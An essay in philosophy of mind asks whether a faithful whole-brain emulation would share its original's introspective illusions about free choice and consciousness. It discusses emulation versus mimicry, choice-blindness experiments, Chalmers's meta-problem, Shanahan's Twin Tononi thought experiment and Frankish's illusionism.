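# Whether emulating a brain would reproduce its introspective illusions

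## What a brain emulation is and what introspective illusions are

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, model its parts and their interactions on a computer, and run the model, which should then behave much as the brain would have. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Philosophers and neuroscientists discuss it partly because it may one day work and partly because it makes concrete the old question of which features of a person depend on how the brain is organised and which, if any, depend on its living cells.

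Those features include mistakes. When people introspect, their choices seem to stay open until the moment they choose, and the sights and sounds of any moment seem to belong to a single scene. Many philosophers and neuroscientists think that one or both of these impressions are inaccurate about what happens in the brain. If so, an emulated brain might or might not make the same mistakes about itself. Another question is how closely some other system would have to resemble a human brain to make them too.

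### Emulation and imitation

The usual definition of brain emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They borrowed the word from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine. In their usage, an emulation mimics the internal causes of a system's outward results, at some suitable level of description, while a simulation mimics the results.

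They also give the difference a mathematical form. Take a system with an internal state x(t), which changes from one moment to the next according to its inputs I, and which yields outputs O(t):

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system has its own state X(t), a rule F for changing that state, and a rule G for producing output. It simulates the first system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as the first system's f, under a one-to-one pairing of their states. Without that second condition, a well-chosen G could produce matching outputs even if the two systems worked quite differently inside. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model would track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which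 the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise and the model follows a course the brain might have taken.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the gap with a large language model (a program that learns to continue text) trained on somebody's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

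The same goes for remarks about one's own mind. A diary full of sentences like "I could just as well have stayed at home" would lead the language model to produce more of them. But the model would produce them from patterns in the text, which might not contain the process that made the author's choices seem open to her.

Emulation does not require anyone to understand the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom think it would be enough to have a sufficiently complete record of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which they change. The large-scale behaviour would then emerge when the model ran. In one of their examples, synchronised oscillations matter for binding, which gives perception its unity. If those oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct model of the neurons will oscillate in the same way, even if the programmers don't know the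 theory. An emulation could reproduce an introspective illusion in the same way, without anyone programming it in.

What counts as an emulation depends on which properties of a brain are relevant, and Sandberg and Bostrom leave that open. Their candidate levels of detail range from whole brain regions down to quantum interactions. For the philosophical question, we can set the engineering aside and assume that emulation succeeds. In this report, an emulation is a faithful copy if it preserves every feature of the brain that affects what its owner thinks, says and does.

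Current work is a long way from that. The most complete models start from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the connectome of one fruit fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons and ran it, untrained, in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas, against 18% when the team shuffled the connections, so the wiring clearly matters a good deal. But only seven of the 15 pathways they tested fully met the criteria they had set in advance, and some of the shortfalls came from things a wiring map leaves out, such as electrical synapses and ongoing background activity. The start-up Eon Systems announced a fly emulation of over 125,000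 neurons in a virtual body, but had not released the part that joined brain to body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Two weeks after the announcement, a preprint described a network based on a worm's connectome that could steer a simulated fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* recounts. Lifelike movement therefore seems to be rather weak evidence of a faithful copy. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a survey of the demonstrations that followed the release of a newer fly connectome, Mineault (2026) writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The raw data for a human emulation do not exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000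 cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

### How introspection goes wrong

Introspection covers the processes by which a system forms judgements about its own current mental states, such as the judgement that it is in pain or that it is seeing something red. An introspective judgement is an internal state that represents the mind as being a certain way, whether or not it leads to speech.

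Introspective error is easiest to understand by starting with an error of ordinary vision. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines have the same length. One ends in arrowheads, with fins that fold back along the line, and the other ends in fins that open outwards. The second line looks longer, even to a person who has measured both with a ruler and fully believes the result. The visual system estimates length automatically, and learning the true lengths does not correct its estimate.

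An introspective illusion is a systematic error of this kind about one's own mind, and it too often persists after the person learns that it is an error. Graziano (2024) points out in *Illusionism Big and Small* that the brain's internal models are all simplifications. For example, an apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, which the eyes and brain reduce to the much simpler property that people call its colour. The brain presumably also has a self-model, a simplified description of itself that it uses for control, planning and report, and it would be odd if that model alone were exact. Some introspective error is therefore likely, but this argument doesn't show where the errors lie. Introspection is also harder to check than vision, because we can't measure an experience the way we can measure a visible object with a ruler.

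Experimenters get round this by arranging to know something about the participant's mind that the participant does not. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out on a table. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the experimenters raised the possibility. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe the causes of their choices and instead rely on a plausible theory of why anyone would choose that way. In support, they noted that outsiders, who had no access to the participants' minds, tended to offer the same explanations.

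In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed the volunteer the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice, but on three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Volunteers noticed only about one swap in eight as it happened. Even counting those who claimed afterwards to have suspected something, they detected no more than about a quarter. When they missed the swap, volunteers explained a choice they had not made, and some of them cited features that only the face in front of them had, such as earrings that the woman they had picked was not wearing. The researchers found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and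 the ones volunteers gave for their real choices. They named the effect choice blindness.

Both experiments show that a sincere and confident account of one's own mind can come from a process quite unlike the one it describes, and that the person giving the account may have no way to tell. So even if a choice seems free, or a scene unified, to everyone who looks inward, that does not settle whether it is. But the experiments concern the reasons for a past choice rather than a present state of mind. The shoppers may have been right about what they noticed in the fabric and wrong only about what decided their choice. Some of the volunteers may have had a poor memory for a face they had seen for a few seconds. The errors also may not persist as the Müller-Lyer illusion does, since a volunteer who sees both photographs side by side and learns of the trick can presumably drop the invented reason.

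### Three views of the mind

What a copy would share with its original depends partly on what mental states are, and three positions come up again and again.

Functionalism is the view that a system's functional organisation determines its mental states. Functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever the system is made of. Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, a critical study of whole brain emulation, uses belief to explain the view's appeal. If a state did not arise from perception, never combined with motives to produce behaviour and never served as a premise in reasoning, it would be hard to see how it could be a belief. A state in a silicon system that did play those roles would have a good claim to be a belief.

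Phenomenal realism holds that mental states really have phenomenal properties, such as the way a pain feels, so there is something it is like to be in them. A phenomenal realist can also be a functionalist, who thinks that any system with the right organisation has the feeling, but realism is compatible with other views. Kent (2019) observes in *Replication Ethics* that, unless functionalism about consciousness is true, even an emulation that captured everything relevant to human behaviour need not be conscious, because the existence or character of consciousness might depend on the physical material as well as the organisation.

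Illusionism rejects phenomenal realism and holds that mental states only seem to have phenomenal properties, because introspection misrepresents them. The name puts people off because it suggests that nothing is there at all. Graziano prefers "caricature", meaning that the brain depicts some real process of its own in a distorted form. Illusionism is a thesis about consciousness and is separate from the claim that free will is an illusion, since someone can reject free will and be quite sure that pains really hurt.

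### Reports, judgements and felt appearances

Whether a copy would "have the same illusion" is therefore more than one question, and Graziano's account of how a person comes to talk about experience shows where to divide it. In his example, Bob looks at an apple and says that he has a subjective experience of it. Activity in his speech network causes the words. Activity in a wider cognitive network, where Bob grasps the idea that he is having an experience, drives the speech network. That idea draws on a lower-level model that represents him as having the experience. His brain builds this model automatically, much as it builds the visual model of the apple. Bob could neither think nor say that he was conscious unless something in his brain carried that information.

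We can ask whether a copy of a brain would produce the same reports as the original, whether it would form the introspective judgements behind those reports, and whether it would undergo the felt appearance, which is what it is like for a choice to seem open or for a scene to seem whole. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar distinction in their list of success criteria. One criterion, at its limit, requires that outsiders who know the person cannot tell the emulation's responses from the original's. Another requires the emulation to have subjective states of the same kind as the original brain would have had. They wrote that it is "not obvious" how the two relate, and left both aside.

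In the Müller-Lyer illusion, "judgement" could mean either the considered belief that the lines are equal or the automatic representation of them as unequal, which persists despite that belief. Introspection may have the same two layers. A neuroscientist who has argued for years that nobody chooses freely may still automatically represent her choice as free when she orders lunch. A copy of her that shared only her considered belief would not reproduce the illusion. It would also need the automatic representation, and that representation would have to persist despite the belief.

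Suppose this neuroscientist orders soup and remarks, "I could just as well have had the salad." A language model trained on her diary and emails might produce the same remark in the same circumstances, but that would show very little about whether anything inside the model represented a choice as open. A faithful copy of her brain, by stipulation, preserves whatever led her to think and say what she did, so there is a strong case that an internal state with the same role as hers lies behind its remark. If someone disconnected the copy's speech output, it could no longer make the remark, but that state could remain.

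We can't tell from either case whether ordering the soup feels like anything to the copy. Mandelbaum notes that functionalism looks reasonable for beliefs but much less so for experiences such as seeing green, and the same doubt applies to the feeling of being free to choose. One can consistently hold that the copy believes its choice was open and that it feels nothing.

If the neuroscientist is right about free will and phenomenal realism is true, then when she orders, she is wrong to judge that her choice is open but right that it feels open. A copy without feelings would make the same two judgments, and both would be wrong. It would share her illusion about choice and also have the illusion that it had felt something. An illusionist would reject this comparison, because on the illusionist view the neuroscientist is already wrong about what her feelings are, and the copy is wrong in exactly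 the same way.

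## Why a faithful copy would make the same judgements about itself

A faithful copy of the neuroscientist would judge, as she does, that it could have had the salad. The reason lies in what causes such judgements, and it holds whether or not they are accurate. The argument has two premises:

1. Every introspective judgement that a person makes has sufficient physical causes in her brain, together with the signals that reach the brain from her body and surroundings.
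2. A faithful copy preserves those causes and the relations among them.

It follows that a copy which receives the same inputs will form the same introspective judgements.

Sandberg and Bostrom's equations make the step explicit. Let p be the one-to-one mapping from each brain state x to a model state X, and let f and F give the next state of the brain and the model. The copy starts in the state paired with hers, so X(0) = p(x(0)). The two systems change by the same rule, so F(I, p(x)) = p(f(I, x)) for every input I and every state x. One moment later, X(1) = F(I, p(x(0))) = p(f(I, x(0))) = p(x(1)), and repeating the step gives X(t) = p(x(t)) for every later time. If her judgement at noon consists in her brain being in one of a certain set of states, the copy at noon is in one of the paired states, with matching causes and effects. For a noisy brain, the claim is only that the copy forms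 a judgement she might well have formed.

This argument doesn't depend on whether the judgements are true. If an automatic process in the original person's brain wrongly represents her choices as open, the copy has a counterpart of that process and makes the same mistake.

Some philosophers think that only conscious things can make judgements. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) suggests that they replace judgements with something weaker, such as a propensity to produce certain sounds and marks. The argument still works with this replacement, but its conclusion is less interesting.

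### From a decision to a sentence

The neuroscientist might say "I could have done otherwise" after lunch because of how her brain chose the meal. When she read the menu, it represented soup and salad as things she could order, then compared them and selected soup.

While this goes on, her brain also keeps track of itself. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, a sceptical survey, notes that research on metacognition (the mind's monitoring of its own states) suggests such tracking is constant. Even ordinary movements arguably require the brain to register its progress towards a goal and whether each part of the plan is working. Chalmers reaches a similar view by imagining how someone would design a robot: a system that has goals and makes judgements will benefit from representing that it has them. So suppose her brain stores a brief description of what happened at lunch: there were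 two options, she was weighing them, nobody forced her, and she picked the soup. The description omits the neural activity that settled the choice, and it represents the salad as something she could have picked.

Her companion asks whether she always has the soup. The question brings the stored description to mind, she thinks that she could have done otherwise, and her language system turns that thought into words.

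The real chain may differ in many details. The argument requires only that some chain of physical causes leads to the judgement. The copy then has a counterpart for each step, and disrupting the same step should have the same effect in both. For instance, damage to her monitoring process might remove the judgement, and the equivalent change to the software should remove it from the copy.

### Where the premises could fail

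Interactionist dualists, who hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain, reject the premise about sufficient physical causes. Descartes thought the mind and brain interact in the pineal gland, while some present-day interactionists think that consciousness collapses the quantum wave function, so that one of several possible physical outcomes occurs. If they are right, a model of the neuroscientist's brain alone lacks one of the causes of her remark, and sooner or later it should behave differently from her.

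If the mind is non-physical, how much the copy's judgements would differ from the original person's depends on how that mind works. Chalmers points out that it might still work in an orderly way. If it carried out a definite computation and affected the brain only through the result, programmers could add that computation to the model without mentioning consciousness, and the copy would again talk as the original person does. Or if consciousness collapsed the wave function with the standard quantum probabilities, a random process with the same probabilities could replace it. The person's judgements would be impossible to copy only if the mind's influence followed no describable pattern. It's hard to see what could count as evidence for such an influence, because whenever an emulation misbehaved, there would be the more ordinary explanation that the engineers had left out something in the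 brain.

Many people who think that experience is more than brain activity still accept that brain processes explain what people say about it. Epiphenomenalists believe that the brain produces non-physical experience, which has no effect on the brain. Some other theorists regard consciousness as essentially biological but allow that a silicon system could have the same functional organisation without being conscious. Chalmers observes that such a system would share our intuitions about the mind. In *Consciousness and Coincidence*, Pautz (2020) argues from causal closure, the principle that nothing outside the physical world intervenes in it. If closure holds, there must be processes in the brain that explain what people say about their experience. Closure is a working assumption of the physical sciences, and nobody has checked it on a whole human brain. Someone can accept it and still deny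 that the copy feels anything.

The premise about preservation is true of any faithful copy by definition, so the doubt must be whether software could be such a copy. Noise and missing detail are practical reasons for doubt. A philosophical reason is that the causes in a brain might be of a kind that a computer cannot have. Chalmers is somewhat attracted to a view he calls realizationism, on which consciousness itself plays the causal roles in human brains that neuroscientists describe from outside. On this view, the neuroscientist's remark about the salad would come from her experience, and the copy's would come from voltages in a chip. But the voltages would have the same pattern of effects, so the copy would make the same remark.

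The remaining condition concerns inputs, and the copy's will soon differ from hers, if only because somebody will tell it that it is an emulation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, includes one respondent's view of how emulations would react to this. The respondent thought a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for the technology would stay enthusiastic, but an emulation of somebody with philosophical reservations would probably be distressed unless that person had made peace with the idea beforehand.

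The copy should be compared with the neuroscientist as she would have been if someone had convinced her that she was an emulation. She would revise her beliefs about her body and her prospects, and perhaps about whether she had ever felt anything, but the way her choices seem to her need not change. She has argued against free will for years and still automatically represents her lunch order as open, and learning about her hardware seems no more likely to change that. Similarly, the lines of the Müller-Lyer figure should still look unequal to an emulation that knows their lengths and knows that it is an emulation. This prediction could fail for any appearance that depends on what a person believes about herself. A sense of being a living animal, for instance, might fade.

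### Twin Tononi

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to Φ, a measure of how far a system works as an irreducible whole. Tononi and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that even a simulation of a human brain exact to every neuron and synapse would experience nothing, because an ordinary computer has very low Φ whatever program it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) examines this claim with a thought experiment in which Tononi is the patient.

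In Shanahan's thought experiment, tiny robots travel through Tononi's blood to his brain and take over his neurons one at a time. They send each neuron's incoming signals to an outside computer, which works out how the neuron would have responded, and they pass the response on to its neighbours. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them moves too, so the feedback loops that gave the brain its high Φ gradually disappear from his head. Nobody tells Tononi about this. Shanahan calls the final result Twin Tononi and stipulates that he behaves exactly as Tononi would have, so even his friends notice nothing. Twin Tononi goes on promoting integrated information theory, denying that digital simulations are conscious and insisting that he is conscious himself.

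Then someone shows Twin Tononi a brain scan. His biological neurons are inactive, and a computer is producing everything he says. He can refuse to believe the scan, give up his claim to be conscious, or give up his view that a digital simulation cannot be conscious. Shanahan sets aside the first option because the scan is accurate. He thinks Twin Tononi is very unlikely to deny being conscious, because Tononi and Koch had described one's own consciousness as the one thing a person is absolutely certain of. Whatever causes Tononi to insist on this has a functional equivalent in the twin. So Twin Tononi comes to accept that a digital simulation can be conscious. To keep his theory, the real Tononi has to say that his twin is wrong about being conscious.

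Shanahan's guess about which option the twin would take is the least certain part of the story. A committed theorist might distrust the scan for years, or even conclude that his theory is right and he has no experience. But Tononi would have done the same on the same evidence, so we cannot tell from the twin's decision whether the twin is conscious. Tononi's certainty gives him no advantage either. If we ask how he knows he is not a simulation, he will presumably answer that he is conscious and that, according to his theory, no simulation is, but his twin would have given the same answer before the scan.

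In a harsher version, the experimenters secretly turn Tononi into his twin, torture the twin, and then restore his biological brain with the new memories included. Tononi complains. To stay consistent, he could say that he felt nothing at the time and that only the memories are horrible. The experimenters then offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memories before switching him back. Shanahan suggests that nobody would accept, however devoted to the theory. He is probably right, but people might refuse because they are unsure, and even someone who thought the theory 95% likely to be true would have an excellent reason to turn the money down.

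Shanahan's more important claim about introspection is that Φ plays no part in causing either man's report. He reasons that Tononi is entitled to say he knows he is conscious only if his consciousness helps cause him to say it, which on Tononi's theory would mean that high Φ helps cause it. Shanahan can imagine a system that works this way. It calculates the Φ of any system, including itself, and reports the result. If engineers replaced its parts with digital equivalents, it would calculate a low value for itself and correctly report that it was not conscious, because it would now be measuring different hardware. But people don't calculate their own Φ before saying they are conscious. Tononi and his twin say the same words through matching causal chains, neither of which includes a measurement of Φ.

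Saying that Φ is involved in neither report may be slightly too strong, because the feedback loops that make Tononi's Φ high help to produce his speech. But replacing them with a low-Φ equivalent does not change what he says. Chalmers raises the same difficulty for the theory. He allows that its defenders might reply that a mechanism can cause reports in some systems even if other systems produce the same reports without it. But he finds it far from obvious how high Φ would cause reports at all.

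Functionalism has the same problem, as Shanahan concedes, because people have no more access to their brains' functional organisation than to their Φ. He responds by denying that "I am conscious" reports a finding. He compares it to a magician stepping out of a box and shouting "Ta da!", which presents the magician and makes no claim that could be false. He may be right, but "I could have had the salad" is a claim about what was possible, and it can be false of both the neuroscientist and her copy.

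### What this implies for human testimony

*What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) recounts an argument that a functionally equivalent simulation would claim to be conscious, and that we have no reason to think it would be lying deliberately. The copy's words would match its judgement. But sincere people can be wrong about their own minds, as when volunteers explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. Sincerity may therefore not settle whether either the copy or the original is conscious.

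Chalmers has worried about this since he was a graduate student. In the notes to *papers on consciousness*, a list of his own work, he describes an early paper about the odd fact that our claims about consciousness should have a reductive explanation even if consciousness has none. He later called this difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgement. If brain processes are enough to explain why he writes that he is conscious, then experience appears to contribute nothing, even to what he writes about it. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that, on Chalmers's theory, a "deranged outer Chalmers" consisting of mere physics writes philosophy papers for no valid reason, and the papers turn out to be right by a separate miracle. An emulation of Chalmers without experience would be that outer Chalmers alone, and it would still write the same papers.

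In 2018 Chalmers turned the paradox into a research programme. The "hard problem" is to explain why brain processes come with experience at all. His "meta-problem" is to explain why people think there is such a problem. This means explaining why they are disposed to judge, for example, that consciousness cannot be physical, that they know it in a special way from the inside, or that a physical duplicate of a person might lack it. An explanation must be topic-neutral, meaning it cannot mention consciousness or anything equivalent. It could cite neural mechanisms, computations, or a model the brain has of itself. Because judging and reporting are brain functions, he counts the meta-problem as one of the "easy" problems of cognitive science, though nobody has solved it.

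Any mechanism that explains why a human brain makes these judgements about itself would also be present in a faithful copy. So an emulated dualist would presumably remain a dualist, and would find it just as baffling that mere circuitry could feel. Much simpler systems can produce fragments of such talk. Chalmers mentions a small program built around a theorem prover, by Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris, whose statements share some of the structure of human reports of experience, though most people would deny that the program is conscious.

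All this invites a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by showing that its origins have nothing to do with whether it is true. If we can explain why people believe in gods without supposing that there are any, the thought goes, then it would be luck if the belief were true. Chalmers formulates the version for consciousness as follows:

1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness is independent of consciousness.
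2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Illusionism does not strictly follow, but it becomes the natural next step. Chalmers returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020), a reply to his commentators. In the emulation version of the argument, if a copy without experience would hold all the neuroscientist's beliefs, her experience seems to have contributed nothing to them. This version assumes that a copy could lack experience, which a functionalist about consciousness would deny.

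Much depends on what "independent" means. We can explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing their brain activity, without mentioning the table, and the same brain activity could occur if there were no table. The belief is still a good one if the table caused it. On the realizationist view, experience causes beliefs about experience in much the same way, even if a description of the brain activity doesn't mention the experience.

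Chalmers's other main reply, which bears more directly on copies, is that experience partly constitutes our beliefs about it. When the neuroscientist attends to the taste of the soup and thinks that it is like *this*, the taste is part of the thought, so nobody can fully explain the thought without mentioning the taste. A copy without experience could not have that belief. It would have what Chalmers calls a quasi-phenomenal judgement, which has the same role in its thinking and the same effect on its speech but does not contain the taste. Keith Frankish, an illusionist, acknowledges in *Not Disillusioned* that realists will make a similar objection, that zombies (imagined duplicates of us without experience) do not share our beliefs about experience.

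If Chalmers is right about this, the original and the copy share everything in a judgement that affects inference, speech and action, but they may not share its whole content. This possible difference hardly matters for the judgement that a choice was open, which is about what she could have done and contains no taste or colour, but it matters more for the judgement that the choice *felt* open.

The reply creates a problem for realists, though. Ross (2016), in *Illusionism and the Epistemological Problems Facing Phenomenal Realism*, argues that if realism is true, the facts about our experience do not depend on our beliefs about it, so it must always be possible for those beliefs to be mistaken. The reply leaves little room for such mistakes, because it holds that the belief contains the experience it describes. Realists could restrict the reply to beliefs formed while attending to a present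 experience, but then it would not cover most of what people say about their minds, including nearly everything they say about how they made a decision.

Chalmers also suggests that direct acquaintance with experience justifies our beliefs about it, whatever caused them. Joseph Levine considers acquaintance the key to the meta-problem, but in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) he admits that, on the version he favours, it is unclear how acquaintance with the contents of experience could supply data for a theory.

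Even if one of these replies succeeds and the beliefs are justified, their truth still looks like remarkable luck. The processes that produce them could apparently have produced the same beliefs without any experience, yet they happen to come with the experience that makes the beliefs true. Chalmers finds this objection strong and thinks realists have not fully answered it.

Pautz thinks the luck depends on which theory we hold. If experiences *are* certain carbon-based brain states, silicon beings with the same functional organisation would lack experiences, but they would have silicon states in the corresponding roles, which he calls "ersatz-experiences". When such a being said it had an orange after-image, its statement would be reliably true of its own kind of state. On this view, our states would be no more valuable than theirs, and our having the carbon kind would not be miraculous.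 A copy's introspective reports could then be as accurate as ours, though about something slightly different.

Pautz argues that the coincidence becomes serious if experiences are distinct from physical states, give us reasons by their nature, and have no effect on the physical world. The laws that link brains to experiences could then have made oranges taste like rotten flesh, and people would still have eaten them eagerly and praised the flavour. Dualists of this kind need to explain why experience and behaviour fit together so well. Interactionists can say that people eat the orange because of how it tastes, but they have to give up causal closure.

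Illusionists avoid the coincidence by denying that there is any experience for our beliefs to match. Frankish (2019) asks in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* what could justify continued confidence in consciousness once we have explained all our intuitions about it. Chalmers answers that people obviously feel pain, and he finds this more certain than any argument to the contrary. A faithful copy of him would say the same with equal conviction. Chalmers anticipates this kind of reply and insists that his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious. Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of this answer cannot adequately support its crucial premise.

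Introspective reports have some value as evidence, though the debunkers are right that we cannot learn from a report alone about any property that could vary while the report's causes stayed the same. When the neuroscientist says she was torn between soup and salad, that is decent evidence that her brain was comparing two options, and the copy's report is equally good evidence about its own processing. When she says her choice was open, that is evidence that she represents it as open. To find out whether it was open, we would have to look at how the choice came about.

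### Emulations and mimics

People often distrust a machine's remarks about its mind because of why the machine makes them. Schwitzgebel turns this distrust into what he calls the mimicry argument. In his sense, a mimic has an easily observed feature because it resembles a model's feature that an audience takes as a sign of something further. Viceroy butterflies have wings like those of monarchs because predators treat the monarch's pattern as a sign of poison. Anyone who knows this can't infer from the pattern that a viceroy is poisonous. It might be, but showing that would require separate evidence.

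Large language models learn to produce text that resembles human text, which human readers take as a sign of understanding and consciousness. Schwitzgebel concludes that their fluent output does not justify attributing consciousness to them. His conclusion is deliberately weak, since it doesn't show that they lack consciousness. It also doesn't apply to every AI system. AlphaGo, for example, became strong by playing Go against itself, and nobody selected its moves because they looked human. Later language models are also rewarded in training for things like correct answers, so they are not such pure mimics, but Schwitzgebel thinks suspicion is still warranted.

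A faithful emulation does not fit the definition of mimicry. Its engineers copy neurons, connections and local rules, and it makes the remark about the salad because the process that produced such remarks in the original is running again. The resemblance is not meant for an audience and would exist even if nobody listened. The mimicry argument does apply to the language model trained on the neuroscientist's diary, which might make the same remark, because the best explanation of its remark is that she used to write similar things.

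So the mimicry argument gives us no reason to doubt that a state like her judgement lies behind the emulation's words, but it also gives us no reason to think that the emulation is conscious. If consciousness requires living tissue, a perfect copy of everything else will lack it, even if the resemblance comes from copying her brain and not from mimicking what she says.

In practice, engineers might mix the two methods. If they could not measure some of her synapses, they might adjust the missing values until the copy's conversation satisfied her family. They would then have chosen those values for their effect on her family. If the values mainly affected how the copy talked about its own mind, that talk would be poor evidence of any underlying judgement until somebody had examined the copy's internal states.

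## Whether copying the judgement copies the illusion

The neuroscientist's copy judges, as she does, that it could have had the salad. If she is under an illusion about her choice, the copy might be under the same illusion, or it might only contain something that leads to the same words. There is a short argument that it shares the illusion:

1. A person is under an introspective illusion when one of her introspective states misrepresents her own mind and keeps doing so after she learns of the error.
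2. What a state represents depends only on its place in the system's functional organisation, that is, on what causes it and what it causes in turn.
3. A faithful copy preserves that organisation.

The copy therefore has a state that represents its choice as open. If processes in her brain determined that she would choose soup, matching processes in the software determined the copy's choice, and the copy's state is false for the same reason as hers. Similarly, if a map puts a village on the wrong side of a river, a scan of the map does too.

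The first premise requires the error to persist because persistence separates an illusion from an ordinary false belief. In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, the philosopher François Kammerer distinguishes two ways an error can persist. In a rich illusion, such as the Müller-Lyer figure, the automatic representation is false. In a sparse illusion, it is accurate but incomplete, and people fill the gap with a false inference. His example is an old stage trick in which a woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. Spectators don't see a head, and they conclude that they can see she has none.

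The neuroscientist's brain may represent her choice of lunch as unsettled, or it may leave out whatever settled the choice, so that she infers that nothing did. The second case would be a sparse illusion. A copy would have the same representation and the same tendency to draw the inference. The difference matters if she tries to overcome the error, because people can learn to resist the inference in a sparse illusion. Her copy could learn to resist it if she could.

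### Frankish's illusionism

The hardest test of the first premise is consciousness, where the supposed illusion is that our mental states feel like anything. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares consciousness to psychokinesis. If somebody seems to move objects by thought, scientists could accept the power and revise physics, explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Frankish thinks we should take the third approach to consciousness too, and treat the phenomenal properties our mental states seem to have as illusory.

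Frankish distinguishes weak from strong illusionism. Weak illusionists think feelings are real but that introspection misrepresents them as private, indescribable or non-physical. Strong illusionists, including Frankish, think there are no phenomenal properties. On his account, introspection detects a complicated set of physical facts about a sensory state, such as the information it carries and the reactions it sets off, and represents them all as one simple feel. He calls the properties it actually detects quasi-phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for instance, is whatever physical property normally makes a person represent herself as having a reddish feel.

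One of his illustrations comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions, but Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks exactly like one from a single angle. In this comparison, introspection is the one angle from which a brain state looks like a feeling.

Frankish responds to the worry that an illusion needs a conscious audience. He argues that once the brain has represented a state as painful, it only has to react to that representation, for example with distress, attention and speech. Many unconscious subsystems can produce these reactions together, and none of them has to act as an audience.

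A faithful copy would have the same representations and the same reactions to them. Frankish says much the same about zombies, whose introspective mechanisms are functionally identical to ours. He thinks there is something it is like to be a zombie, in the only sense of the phrase he accepts, because a zombie represents its own experiences to itself. So on his view there is no further feeling that the copy could lack.

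### Whether a seeming has to be felt

Many realists think this misunderstands what it is for something to seem a certain way. The Müller-Lyer lines can look unequal when they are equal, because a line's apparent length can differ from its actual length. Feelings seem to allow no such difference, since anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. John Searle wrote that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". On this view, the neuroscientist's choice seems open to her in the full sense only if she feels that it is open, and whether it seems open to the copy depends on whether the copy feels anything.

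Frankish answers that "seeming to have a green experience" has two meanings. It could mean having an inner experience that feels just like seeing green, which obviously involves a real feeling. Illusionists use it to mean representing oneself as having such an experience, which a system could do without having one. Realists may reply that this kind of representing is nothing like seeing green, but that is the point in dispute.

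A related objection is that "it seems green to me" is already the cautious thing to say, so it makes no sense to retreat to "it seems to seem green to me". Frankish agrees that we treat sincere reports of experience as authoritative. But he suggests, following Daniel Dennett, that this authority may be like a novelist's authority over her characters, which doesn't come from observing them.

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, argues that the second meaning is not available. Like Chalmers, she holds that a thought about a present feeling contains the feeling, so nobody could have the thought without it. Illusionism stated in the first person becomes "I am aware of this, but this does not exist". Balog thinks we can reject that without further evidence, as Descartes rejected the idea that he was not thinking.

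She admits that the claim doesn't look absurd when stated in terms of brain processes. But "water is not H2O" doesn't look absurd either, even though it expresses the same false proposition as "water is not water".

This argument works only if thoughts about experience contain it, and Frankish gives a reason to doubt that containing an experience would help a thought represent it. Putting iron filings into a written symbol would not make the symbol stand for iron. Some mechanism would have to detect the feel and pass the information to the rest of the mind, and an illusionist can say that this mechanism does all the representing. Frankish makes a similar point against Chalmers's view that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. To remember or talk about an experience, a person has to represent it, and representations can be wrong, so the certainty that acquaintance is supposed to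 give would not extend to her memories or to what she says.

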